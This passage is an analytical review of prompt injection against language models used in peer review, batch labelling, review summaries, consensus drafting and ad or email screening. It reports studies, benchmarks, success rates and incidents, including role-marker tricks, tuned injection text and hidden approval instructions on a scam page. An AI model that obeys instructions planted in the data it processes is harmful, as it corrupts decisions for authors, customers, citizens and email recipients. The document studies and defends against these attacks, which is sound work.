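The outlines are the most careful of these instructions because they include a few easily fixed faults, which make the review more believable. Most of the others are crude. Seven of the ten requests for a positive review have identical wording, which Lin thinks authors probably copied from one another.

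The count of 18 is a minimum and doesn't measure how common the practice is. A search for known phrases misses other wording, and most conference submissions are not public. An author could also hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper, and Lin's search would miss it. The same searches on four other preprint servers found nothing, and a search of Google Scholar found no published papers with hidden instructions.

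Both now have known cases. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found an instruction hidden in a figure of a preprint on SSRN, one of the four servers. The journal version of that paper doesn't contain it, which fits Lin's suspicion that authors remove such instructions before publication. Another hidden instruction remained in an article published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies.

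### Were the authors setting traps?

Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others defended it as a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI. They argued that if a conference forbids AI reviews, hidden text affects only reviewers who break that rule, and exposes them.

Lin rejects this defence because the instructions in all 18 papers asked for something that would help the papers' authors. A trap only needs to leave a recognisable sign in the review, and it can do that without benefiting the person who sets it. For instance, an author could have told the model to review a completely different paper.

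The complaint behind this defence is real, though. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites an estimate that AI assisted at least 15.8% of the reviews at one large conference in 2024. Authors who suspect that a model wrote a review have few ways to check. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) describes two non-malicious motives for hiding text: to stop a model from producing a usable review, and to mark its output so that the author can later prove where it came from. Lin also accepts that motives probably varied and that some authors may have copied the text without much thought.

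A hidden request for praise is a poor way to catch reviewers who use AI. A glowing review doesn't prove that a model wrote it, since some reviewers will simply like the paper. To catch anyone, the author would also have to report the favourable review and give up its benefit, which few would want to do.

### Testing the hidden text

Collu and colleagues first tested whether one of the instructions found in real papers worked. They took two papers that ICLR, a machine learning conference, had rejected, and asked GPT-4o to review each five times with the hidden text and five times without it. With the hidden text, the average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. Every review still listed weaknesses. GPT-4o already scored the rejected papers so highly without the instruction that there was little room for improvement.

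The researchers then wrote five hidden texts of their own. Two were meant to produce a favourable review. Two were markers, one meant to make the model swap certain letters for lookalikes from another alphabet and the other to make it mention an irrelevant theorem. The fifth was meant to make the model abandon the review. To imitate real use, the researchers asked four academics what they would type to get a review from a chatbot, and tried each hidden text with all four requests. The table gives average scores out of 10, followed by the share of replies in which the markers and the fifth text worked.

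| Model | Papers | No hidden text | Favourable text 1 | Favourable text 2 | Swapped letters | Irrelevant theorem | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 | 78% | 35% | 100% |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 | 63% | 49% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | 100% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was more susceptible than GPT-4o. Collu and colleagues suggest that it may process the whole document more closely, including the hidden text. Gemini's scores rose by only 0.5 to 1 point. The researchers adjusted the text to each model by trial and error, so the figures show what a persistent author could achieve rather than what a typical author would. For Claude, this took dozens of attempts, and usage limits allowed them to try only one kind of attack.

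Much of the effect came from a marker before each instruction, like those developers use to show where a new user message begins. For two papers, the letter-swapping text worked on GPT-4o in 90 to 95% of replies with the marker and 0 to 5% without it. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that injections succeed more often when a model confuses the roles in its input. The disruptive text depended much less on the marker and still worked in 80 to 93% of replies without it.

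Collu and colleagues also tested five of the hidden texts that Lin had collected from real papers. None had a measurable effect on GPT-4o's scores. The researchers conclude that these texts "did not meaningfully affect the peer-review process", but a test of one model on two papers can't show that. Reviewers use other models too, and some are much easier to influence.

### The same instruction on twelve models

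In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues tested the short instruction that Lin had found in seven papers. They tested it on twelve models, the newest from May 2026, using 898 papers from three past machine learning conferences. Each model reviewed every paper with and without the instruction, which the researchers disguised on the page as an ordinary notice. They then looked only at papers the model had scored below 8 out of 10, their threshold for an acceptance-level rating. These are the results for some of the models on ICLR 2025 papers.

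| Model | Papers below 8 without injection | Of these, score rose | Of these, reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8% | 75.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.4% | 35.7% | 25.0% |

A text that had no effect on GPT-4o raised about three quarters of the low scores from Google's Flash models, including one released in May 2026. It had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their true susceptibility may be even lower, because Li and colleagues report no second run on the unaltered papers. If a model's scores vary slightly between runs, some papers with low first scores will score higher the second time without any injection.

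The Flash models score papers too highly even without injection, which is a bigger problem than the injection itself. They gave 8 or more to about 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers with no hidden text, although the conference had rejected roughly a quarter of the sample. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction lifted about 8% more of the papers (0.133 × 0.626) over that threshold. An organiser who relied on such a model would accept nearly all papers, with or without hidden instructions.

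Success also varied between sets of papers. GPT-4o-mini raised 91.9% of its low scores for ICLR 2023 but only 25.8% for ICLR 2025, with the same instruction and rating scale. The researchers do not explain the gap. A failure rate measured on one batch may therefore not hold for the next, even with the same model and attack. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction had the largest effect and its position also mattered, but repeating it didn't reliably help.

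The reviewer's request also matters. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review, the hidden text had no effect. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, asked three models for strict and critical reviews of 20 altered papers and still got mostly lukewarm acceptances. However, they report scores only for the altered versions, and two of the models gave mostly between 6 and 8. Since GPT-4o gave rejected papers almost 8 without any hidden text, those scores are weak evidence that the injection had any effect.

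### Higher scores without hidden text

An author may not need hidden instructions to influence an AI reviewer. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded paper abstracts without changing their scientific content. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. It raised the average rating out of 10 by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

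GPT-5.4 mini also appears in the experiment of Li and colleagues, where the hidden instruction never raised a paper to 8. A model can therefore resist an explicit command and still respond to flattering presentation. Wang and colleagues cite a similar gain from rewriting whole papers, where repeated revision in response to AI feedback raised scores by an average of 1.21 points while the scientific evidence stayed the same. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text exposes hidden skills in a résumé, but it finds nothing here because all of the text is visible. It is also hard to distinguish manipulation from good writing.

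None of these experiments followed a paper to a real decision. Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence that manipulation has changed official conference or journal decisions. The clearest evidence that hidden text affects real reviews comes from conference organisers, who used it themselves.

### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML, another large machine learning conference, had two policies for reviewers in 2026. Policy A forbade any use of language models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers did not put anyone who strongly preferred Policy B under Policy A. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked whether the Policy A reviewers complied.

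The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submission. They then added text, invisible to human readers, to the paper's PDF, telling a model to include both phrases in its review. If a Policy A reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the reply into the form, the submitted review would usually contain both phrases. The organisers searched the reviews for each paper's pair, and a person checked every match.

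They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people. Of these people, 51 had used a model for more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed them from the reviewer pool. ICML requires many submissions to name one of their authors as a reviewer. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the named reviewer had broken the agreement.

With penalties this severe, a false alarm would be serious. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of drawing any given pair of phrases at less than one in ten billion. The dictionary allows

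170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

different pairs, so the figure is right, but it isn't quite the chance of wrongly accusing someone. A review written without a model matches by accident if it happens to contain both of the paper's phrases. If *m* phrases from the dictionary occur in the review, the probability of that is

*m*(*m* − 1)/2 ÷ 14.4 billion

Even if every review contained 100 dictionary phrases, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in three million per review. ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews, going by the organisers' percentages, so the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.03. The phrases are random, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer who does not use a model never sees them. A more likely mistake would be to flag a reviewer who had noticed the hidden text and quoted it in a complaint, which the manual check was meant to catch.

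### What the 795 reviews do and don't show

The organisers had in effect carried out a stored prompt injection on their own submissions. In tests of leading models shortly before the submission deadline, most followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The instruction was hidden in ordinary research papers and was unrelated to the reviewer's request. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the rate depends partly on how a model reads a PDF. In those 795 cases, the reviewers who pasted the replies either did not notice the two extra phrases or did not care, so having a person between the model and the decision was no safeguard.

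However, models may follow a harmless request to include a phrase more readily than a request to change a verdict. Wang and colleagues report that a requested citation appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews in the research that the ICML method builds on. Lin cites the same percentage, apparently from the same research, as evidence that hidden instructions can be highly effective. But the figure measures how often models add a harmless detail, and is weak evidence of how often they would recommend a bad paper. GPT-5.4 was nearly immune to the request for praise, so the two rates could be far apart. In a batch pipeline, a model that refuses to inflate a score may therefore still let hidden text alter other parts of its output.

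It is tempting to read the 1% as the share of reviewers who use AI, but the method cannot measure that. The number of reviews it catches is roughly

*N* × *u* × *c* × *s*

where *N* is the number of Policy A reviews, *u* the share for which the reviewer gave the PDF to a model, *c* the share of those in which the model obeyed, and *s* the share of the resulting reviews in which both phrases survived editing. The organisers know the product and have a rough idea of *c*. At 80% compliance, 795 detected reviews would imply about 1,000, before counting anyone who rewrote the reply or removed the hidden text. Information about the check was public for almost the whole review period, so careful offenders had plenty of time to avoid it.

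The 1% also has the wrong denominator for this purpose, because it is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, where using a model was often legitimate and the organisers took no action. The rate among Policy A reviews must be higher, but Agarwal and colleagues don't say how many of those there were. Policy A reviewers had also agreed not to use a model, so they probably differ from reviewers in general. The earlier estimate of at least 15.8% for ICLR 2024, which covers AI assistance of any kind, gives an idea of how much a check for careless copying could miss.

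### The dispute over organisers' traps

NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference, used a similar check later in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing for the conference, objected that treating reviewers as suspects does not build a healthy reviewing culture (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

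Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. When he found an instruction in the first of his eight papers, he assumed its authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection only after finding an instruction in a second paper and reading about the check online. He fears that other reviewers may have made the same mistake and not corrected it. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who get in touch not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help reviewers who never ask.

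Sara Atito of the University of Surrey saw the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. If the requested phrases were also the same, ICML's reassuring calculation would not apply to NeurIPS, because it depends on a new random pair of phrases for each paper. Atito mainly objects that using such traps blames reviewers for systemic problems.

Nihar Shah, who led the ICML check, says that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without any effort. He has a good case for ICML, because the reviewers had chosen or accepted a rule against AI, the hidden text favoured no paper, and a person looked at each match before anyone was penalised. General detectors of AI writing are a poor alternative because they sometimes classify a human review with permitted AI polishing as fully AI-generated,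 according to evidence cited by Wang and colleagues. Lin, who condemns authors' hidden prompts, proposes harmless markers for journals as well.

ICML's check also affected reviewers who had followed the rules. The organisers put the hidden text into every submission, so it reached the models that Policy B reviewers were allowed to use. A reviewer who asked one of these models for help with a difficult paper could have received an answer containing two irrelevant phrases.

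### Rules against authors' injections

Lin classes authors' hidden prompts as a "questionable research practice", a category below misconduct, partly because the label doesn't require proof of intent. The ICLR 2026 policy goes further and treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to Li and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that AISTATS 2026, a conference on AI and statistics, does the same for instructions that ask for a favourable review, and also forbids reviewers to use language models.

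Rules on reviewers' use of AI vary more. Lin cites a 2024 survey of 100 leading medical journals, in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. Elsevier prohibits it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allow limited use if the reviewer discloses it. An author may therefore not know whether a model will read the manuscript with the journal's permission.

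The two conference rules also differ on whether an author may hide a harmless marker to detect AI reviews. The AISTATS rule, as Wang and colleagues describe it, would not cover such a marker, because the author would not be asking for a favourable review. The ICLR rule, as Li and colleagues describe it, makes no exception for one, although it could be the same kind of marker that ICML's organisers put into every paper.

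## Customer queries and reviews that share one prompt

An instruction hidden in a manuscript changes the review of that manuscript. When an operator puts several records into one model call, an instruction in one record can also change the answers about the others, as it did in the pool of ten résumés. In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed shared calls to save tokens and time, and found similar or better performance on ten datasets.

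### What the operator saves

A prompt for sorting text usually contains definitions, rules and worked examples, and an operator who makes one call per record pays for all of that every time. If the instructions take *P* tokens and a record takes *L*, a call with *n* records uses

*P*/*n* + *L*

input tokens per record. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, used a prompt of about 2,300 tokens to code tweets on four questions at once. They list Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens. For 100,000 reviews of 50 tokens each, the input would cost:

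| Records per call | Input tokens per record | Cost of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,350 | $235.00 |
| 25 | 142 | $14.20 |
| 100 | 73 | $7.30 |

The cost of output hardly changes, because the model writes the same labels either way.

Accuracy seems to hold up well when a moderate number of records share a prompt. Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on 3,962 human-labelled tweets, and six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per call. At 250 or more, two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) also reports that accuracy fell steeply for three Qwen3 models once batches grew too large. An operator who reads these results would probably choose 25 to 100 records per call, the range Pipal and colleagues recommend.

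### How records affect each other without an attacker

With separate calls, the answer for record *i* is

*y*ᵢ = *f*(*p*, *x*ᵢ)

where *p* is the operator's prompt and *x*ᵢ is the record. With a shared call, it is one part of a joint result:

(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = *f*(*p*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

A record that has a prompt to itself can spoil only its own answer. When several records share a prompt, every record is part of the input for every answer. The model also writes the answers one after another, so a later answer can depend on earlier ones.

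Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how the other items in a batch influence a model's judgment of each item when no attacker is present. They gave five small open-weight models 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches and ran them again. Reshuffling changed 11 to 22% of the yes-or-no decisions when the task was to judge harmful comments or grade short answers. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed no more than 8.4%. In one case, a model graded a student's correct answer as correct on its own but as only partly correct in two of three batches, each time with high confidence.

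The size of the effect depends on the task. Only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions changed for star ratings of Yelp reviews, which are easier to judge. Four larger models changed 6 to 15% of their decisions on the two harder tasks.

To find out how one record influences a later answer, Xie and Alanwar stopped the models partway through a reply and edited the context. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9 to 26%. A record can therefore influence a later answer directly or through the verdicts the model has already written.

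These results do not contradict those of Pipal and colleagues, who measured accuracy, not whether individual labels stayed the same. Two runs that each get 20% of the records wrong have equal accuracy but can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. Such disagreement may not matter to a researcher who wants totals, but it matters to a customer whose complaint gets a different label because of the other complaints in the prompt.

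Xie and Alanwar recommend one call per record for ambiguous items, with a cached prefix, so the provider processes the shared instructions once and reuses the result. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for the reused tokens, the input in the example above would cost $28. The shared call would then save only about $14 per 100,000 reviews, a small saving for letting each record affect 24 others.

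### BATCHSAFEBENCH: one query against the rest

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, tested what happens when someone exploits this influence. They imagined a service centre that combines several customers' queries in one prompt, where one customer adds an instruction about how to answer everyone.

Their benchmark, BATCHSAFEBENCH, has 150 such instructions. Fifty are *content attacks*, which add text such as an advertisement or phishing link to each answer. The other 100 are *reasoning attacks*, which alter the answers themselves, 50 for maths problems and 50 for reading comprehension. Yue and Yao took 200 maths questions and 200 reading comprehension questions and grouped each set in fives, which gave 80 batches. They ran each batch once with each of the 50 content attacks and each of the 50 reasoning attacks for its subject, placing the instruction in one random question,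 for a total of 8,000 batches.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the intended effect, using a separate checking prompt for each instruction. The table gives the average success rate in three conditions: with no defence, with a line in the operator's prompt telling the model to treat every query independently, and with that line plus an attacker who tried to cancel it.

| Model | No defence | Defensive line | Defensive line, attacker tries to cancel it |
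|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 batches) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

The reasoning attacks cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the maths problems from 92.0% in clean batches to 24.6% in batches containing one of these instructions. Yue and Yao suspect that the more capable models did worse because they are better at following instructions, whoever wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't fit that pattern, since it was among the most accurate models and a single defensive line protected it almost completely.

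Doubling the batch from five questions per call to ten barely changed the attack's success rate against GPT-4o, which went from 92.6% to 91.9%. If that rate holds for the other customers' answers, one hostile query spoils between three and four of them in a batch of five and about eight in a batch of ten. The attack worked best when the instruction was in the first question. It worked much less often when the instruction asked for openly offensive text (30.9% for GPT-4o), so most of the models were better at resisting requests for offensive language than at ignoring instructions in one query about how to answer another.

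Yue and Yao also trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise an attacked batch from the model's internal activity at the last token of the input. On the two small models they tested, the probe was right about 98% and 94% of the time for instructions it had seen in training, and 93% and 92% for new ones. The 93% is a little uncertain because the detailed scores behind it average 94.3% and duplicate another row of the results.

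As with résumés, most alarms would be false if attacks are rare, but here a false alarm is cheap. Yue and Yao suggest that the operator rerun a flagged batch as separate calls, so with an 8% false alarm rate the operator would pay full price for 8% of the batches. But the probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API don't normally have.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on the leading models of 2026. Those may well resist plain commands better, as most of the models in Ye and colleagues' web-page tests did. The benchmark also uses exam questions with free-text answers and doesn't test a deployed system. A pipeline that accepts only one label per record would not output a phishing link, though an injected instruction to change every label could still work.

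### One altered review among a hundred

An operator who wants a label for each record can go back to separate calls. It is harder to separate the records when the output is one summary of all of them:

*s* = *f*(*p*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that summarises product reviews. The assistant has no tools and can't buy anything, but a reviewer could still plant an instruction to promote one product or discredit another.

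In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) ran this experiment on Amazon reviews. For each product, they gave a model 100 reviews in random order, including one they had altered to make the summary condemn the product. They counted the attack as successful if the summary contained a particular damning word, and averaged the results over 50 random orders. An attacker in this position doesn't know the other reviews or where their own will appear among them.

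A handwritten command, of a kind that earlier work had found effective on single documents, succeeded in 5.9% of trials on average across seven open-weight models, and never on four of them. Text tuned by computer against each model succeeded in 99.0%. The zeros show that, at least with those four models, the word counted as a sign of success seldom appears without a successful attack.

The gap between 5.9% and 99.0% also suggests who could carry out this attack. An annoyed customer who types a command into a review would probably fail. A competitor with some technical skill and a rented graphics processor might succeed, since tuning took less than four hours for most of the models and the same text worked on products it had not been tuned for. Closed models were harder to attack. Text tuned only on open models succeeded in 24.0% of trials on GPT-4o. The rate rose to 95.2% when the researchers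 also used the token probabilities that OpenAI's API returned, but this took about 120,000 queries, which would give the provider a chance to notice.

Simple changes to the pipeline did little to stop the attack. Labelling each review with its number left the success rate at 96.3%. Another defence, which drops one random review, repeats this 50 times and takes the majority result, left it at 99.3%. This fails because each deletion has only about a 1 in 100 chance of removing the altered review. The attack still succeeded in 63.8% of trials against a version of Llama 3 8B trained with SecAlign, a method for resisting injection.

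Detectors that checked the reviews one by one also performed poorly. DataSentinel wrongly flagged only 0.2% of clean text here but missed 79.6% of the altered reviews. In the hireEZ test, it flagged nearly every honest résumé, so its error rates on one kind of record evidently don't reliably predict its error rates on another.

### One comment among five

Public consultations have the same structure as review summaries, but with fewer records and higher stakes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a 2023 British experiment. Groups of about five people wrote down their opinions on a policy question, and a language model drafted a statement of their common ground.

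Gudiño-Rosero took 62 of these questions and replaced one participant's opinion with an injected text that pushed for or against the policy. Seven small or inexpensive models then wrote consensus statements from the original and altered sets of opinions. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. Gudiño-Rosero kept only the cases where the original statement matched the group's majority, which left 35,521 pairs.

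Texts supporting the policy turned 79.2% of the ambiguous statements and 58% of the disagreeing ones into agreement. Texts opposing it turned 49.2% of the ambiguous statements and 35.3% of the agreeing ones into disagreement. In nearly all models, attacks that matched the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties worked more often than those that matched the manifestos of left-wing pro-independence parties. This need not be a political bias in the models, because the two sets of attacks may involve different questions.

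Gudiño-Rosero attributes the weakness of ambiguous cases to the lack of a clear majority for the model to rely on. Part of the weakness has a simpler explanation, which is that replacing one person's text changes the headcount. Suppose two people support a policy, two oppose it and one is unsure. If a text in favour replaces an opponent's, the group has three supporters and one opponent, and the model should write a statement of agreement. An honest supporter in the same place would have had the same effect. Headcount explains less of the 58%, because replacing one text cannot overturn a clear majority, though it can reverse a vote of three to two.

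The tests of defences, all on Llama 3.1 8B, support the same conclusion. Without a defence, 57.9% of statements changed. A filter that replaced suspicious opinions with a note that they had been deleted caught 99.3% of the injected texts and none of the genuine ones, but the rate fell only to 47.7%. Much of the remaining change can't have come from the injected wording, because the filter had removed nearly all of it. The missing opinions, the notes or the model's poor counting could each be responsible.

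Two further steps helped more. Converting each opinion into a position with a few bullet points lowered the rate to 41.6%, and training the model to tally the positions before writing lowered it to 20.2%. The finished system also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

### An injected instruction or an ordinary false review

A competitor who falsely claims in a review that a toaster broke after two days gives the model bad data, as does an applicant who hides invented skills in a résumé. An injected instruction gives the review's author more influence over the summary than the review's content could justify. A changed summary looks much the same whether the cause was a false claim or an injected instruction.

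In the consensus study, direct orders and texts insisting that no agreement was possible changed more statements than emotional appeals, false authority or misleading statistics did. An earlier version of the study, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, prints the texts, and all eight emotional appeals also include instructions on what the consensus statement should contain. The comparison is therefore between blunt instructions and instructions combined with rhetoric. Neither version has a condition in which a participant lies without also giving instructions, so the results don't show whether commands work better than lies.

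A cleaner experiment would put three texts in the same place: a harmless review, a false review, and the same false review with an instruction added. If *S* is some score of the summary, such as how negative it is, then

effect of the false claim = E[*S* | false] − E[*S* | harmless]

effect of the instruction = E[*S* | false + instruction] − E[*S* | false]

where E is the average over many random orders of the other reviews. The averaging matters because, as Xie and Alanwar found, a new order can change results by itself. The texts should also be equally long, so that extra length does not pass for the effect of an instruction.

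A second kind of evidence is how a record's influence changes with the number of records. In a fair average, one review among *n* has a weight of 1/*n*. If 100 reviews average 4.5 stars and somebody replaces a typical one with a one-star fake, the average falls by 3.5/100, or 0.035 stars. The influence of an ordinary fake should therefore shrink as reviews accumulate. But the success of injected instructions barely declined between five and ten queries in BATCHSAFEBENCH, and the tuned text succeeded almost every time among 100 reviews. Disproportionate influence doesn't prove injection, though, because a good summary should mention one reviewer's report that the toaster caught fire, no matter how many others were happy with it.

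A false complaint about a toaster gives a model no reason to add a web address to its answer to another customer's refund question. The content attacks in BATCHSAFEBENCH, which affect unrelated records in this way, are therefore clearer evidence of injection than a changed label or a more negative summary would be.

An operator who suspects a particular review can apply the same logic later by rerunning the summary twice, first without the review, then with the review's factual claims but not the sentence that addresses the model. This works only if the operator has kept the prompt, the model version and the exact set of reviews in their original order.

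## Advertisements and emails written to pass an automated check

An advertising platform can have a model check each advertisement before it runs, and a mail provider can have one check each email before it reaches an inbox. People who submit scam advertisements, or send phishing emails to trick others into giving away passwords, want the model to miss something, whereas job applicants and manuscript authors want it to react to something in their records. The software acts on a single label, such as "approve" or "reject", whatever reasoning the model produces.

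### Why one wrong label is enough

When applicants are ranked against each other, cheating helps each of them less as more of them do it. A screening model compares each item with a threshold, so a thousand advertisements can all run using the same trick. A candidate who cheats their way onto a shortlist still faces an interview, but the next person to assess an approved phishing email is the recipient it was meant to deceive.

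The sender can also try repeatedly. If each reworded version has a probability *q* of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 1% and 100 versions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one version will often catch the next, and a platform can ban an account after a few rejections. Still, a success rate too low to be useful to a job applicant may be high enough for a spammer. An advertiser also normally finds out whether the platform approved the advertisement, which helps in improving the next attempt.

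Operators hear mostly about legitimate advertisements that a model wrongly rejects, because the businesses complain, whereas a scammer has no reason to report an advertisement that the model wrongly approves.

An injection can sometimes get an item past the check without producing the wrong label, by making the model refuse the task or return something that the software can't parse. The unlabelled item then passes if the developer built the pipeline to let such items through, but it is only delayed if the pipeline holds them for a person to review.

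### The scam page that Unit 42 found

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a web page aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first reported the page in December 2025 and knows of no earlier case of this kind. The page sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Text in its code that visitors can't see presents the advertisement as already checked by a compliance team and tells the reviewing model to approve it.

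The researchers counted 24 such attempts in one example of the page. Some use styling to make text invisible, some sit in code that a browser doesn't display, and others appear only after a script has run. The wording also varies, and includes several languages and encodings. This repetition makes sense if the page's author doesn't know how the reviewing system reads a page, since only one attempt has to reach the model. The author also labelled the attempts by method, which suggests somebody working through a list of known techniques without knowing which ones worked.

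Unit 42 found the page in its telemetry, the data that a security company gathers as its systems examine web content. Telemetry can show what a page contains, but not whether an advertising platform's model ever read the page or how it responded. The article names no platform and does not establish that the advertisement passed a review.

Unit 42 is not aware of any confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system, so this case is only a known attempt, even though one of the article's headings calls it a "bypass". Unit 42 rates the severity of such attacks as "high", but it bases the rating on what the attackers wanted, because it has little information about which attacks work.

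Attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5% of the attacker intents in the telemetry according to the article's text, but 5.5% according to the description of the accompanying chart. The chart's shares add up to 99.5% with the first figure and 95.5% with the second, so 9.5% is probably right. Without a total, we can't calculate how many pages were involved. The largest group, at 28.6%, only tried to make a model produce irrelevant output.

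### Google's search of the public web

In 2026, Google published a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers first looked for well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles and research papers about prompt injection.

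The second step is itself a batch pipeline that reads text from outsiders, so an injection could in principle cause Gemini to clear the page that contains it. Google does not say whether the human reviewers also sampled pages that Gemini had cleared.

Most of the injections fell into six categories. Some were pranks, such as a request that AI assistants change their tone. Others were meant to add useful context to summaries, promote a business, or keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. The two malicious categories were data theft and destruction, such as commands to delete a user's files. Google found few attempts at data theft and no significant number of attacks using advanced methods, such as those security researchers had published in 2025. None of the six categories covers text written to get an advertisement or email approved.

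Detections in the malicious categories rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Snapshot size also affects the number of detections. A snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion, and Google doesn't state whether it adjusted for such differences. The figure is consistent with growing interest in injection but is weak evidence of how fast that interest is growing.

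Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) and found 27,860 possible injections. After a manual check, 12,075 remained, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' operators had written 80.6% of these, often to deter or disrupt automated data collection.

These researchers also had 13 models summarise injected web pages in four formats, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at a rate of up to 8%. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. A pipeline that strips the formatting from emails or web pages to save tokens may therefore remove clues that help a model ignore hidden text.

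Some news coverage reported the attempts Google observed as successes. AI News (2026) said that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", whereas Google concluded that attackers were experimenting. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was more careful, reporting that neither Google's study nor one published the same week by the security company Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

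### Why web pages are a poor guide to private records

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or forbid crawling, so it contains little social media. It also has no access to private emails, support tickets, or advertisements awaiting review. Crawl data can show which wordings are in circulation, who publishes them and roughly what they are for, but not how often people put them into private records.

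An operator also cannot assume that the rate found in one kind of record applies to another. About one in 1,400 of the hireEZ résumés contained hidden instructions, roughly 90 times the share of web pages that Khodayari and colleagues found. The detection methods differ, so the ratio is only approximate. A large gap is still plausible, because applicants can guess that a model will read their résumés and have a job to gain, while most website owners have no particular decision to influence.

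Text that outsiders post on someone else's site is the closest thing in the crawl to a record. Contributions such as job postings accounted for 17.6% of the injections, and user comments for 1.8% (220 cases).

### Emails that address the filter

Companies that filter email can see private messages, so most of the evidence about injected emails comes from them. They also sell protection against these emails and can publish only the ones that they or their customers noticed.

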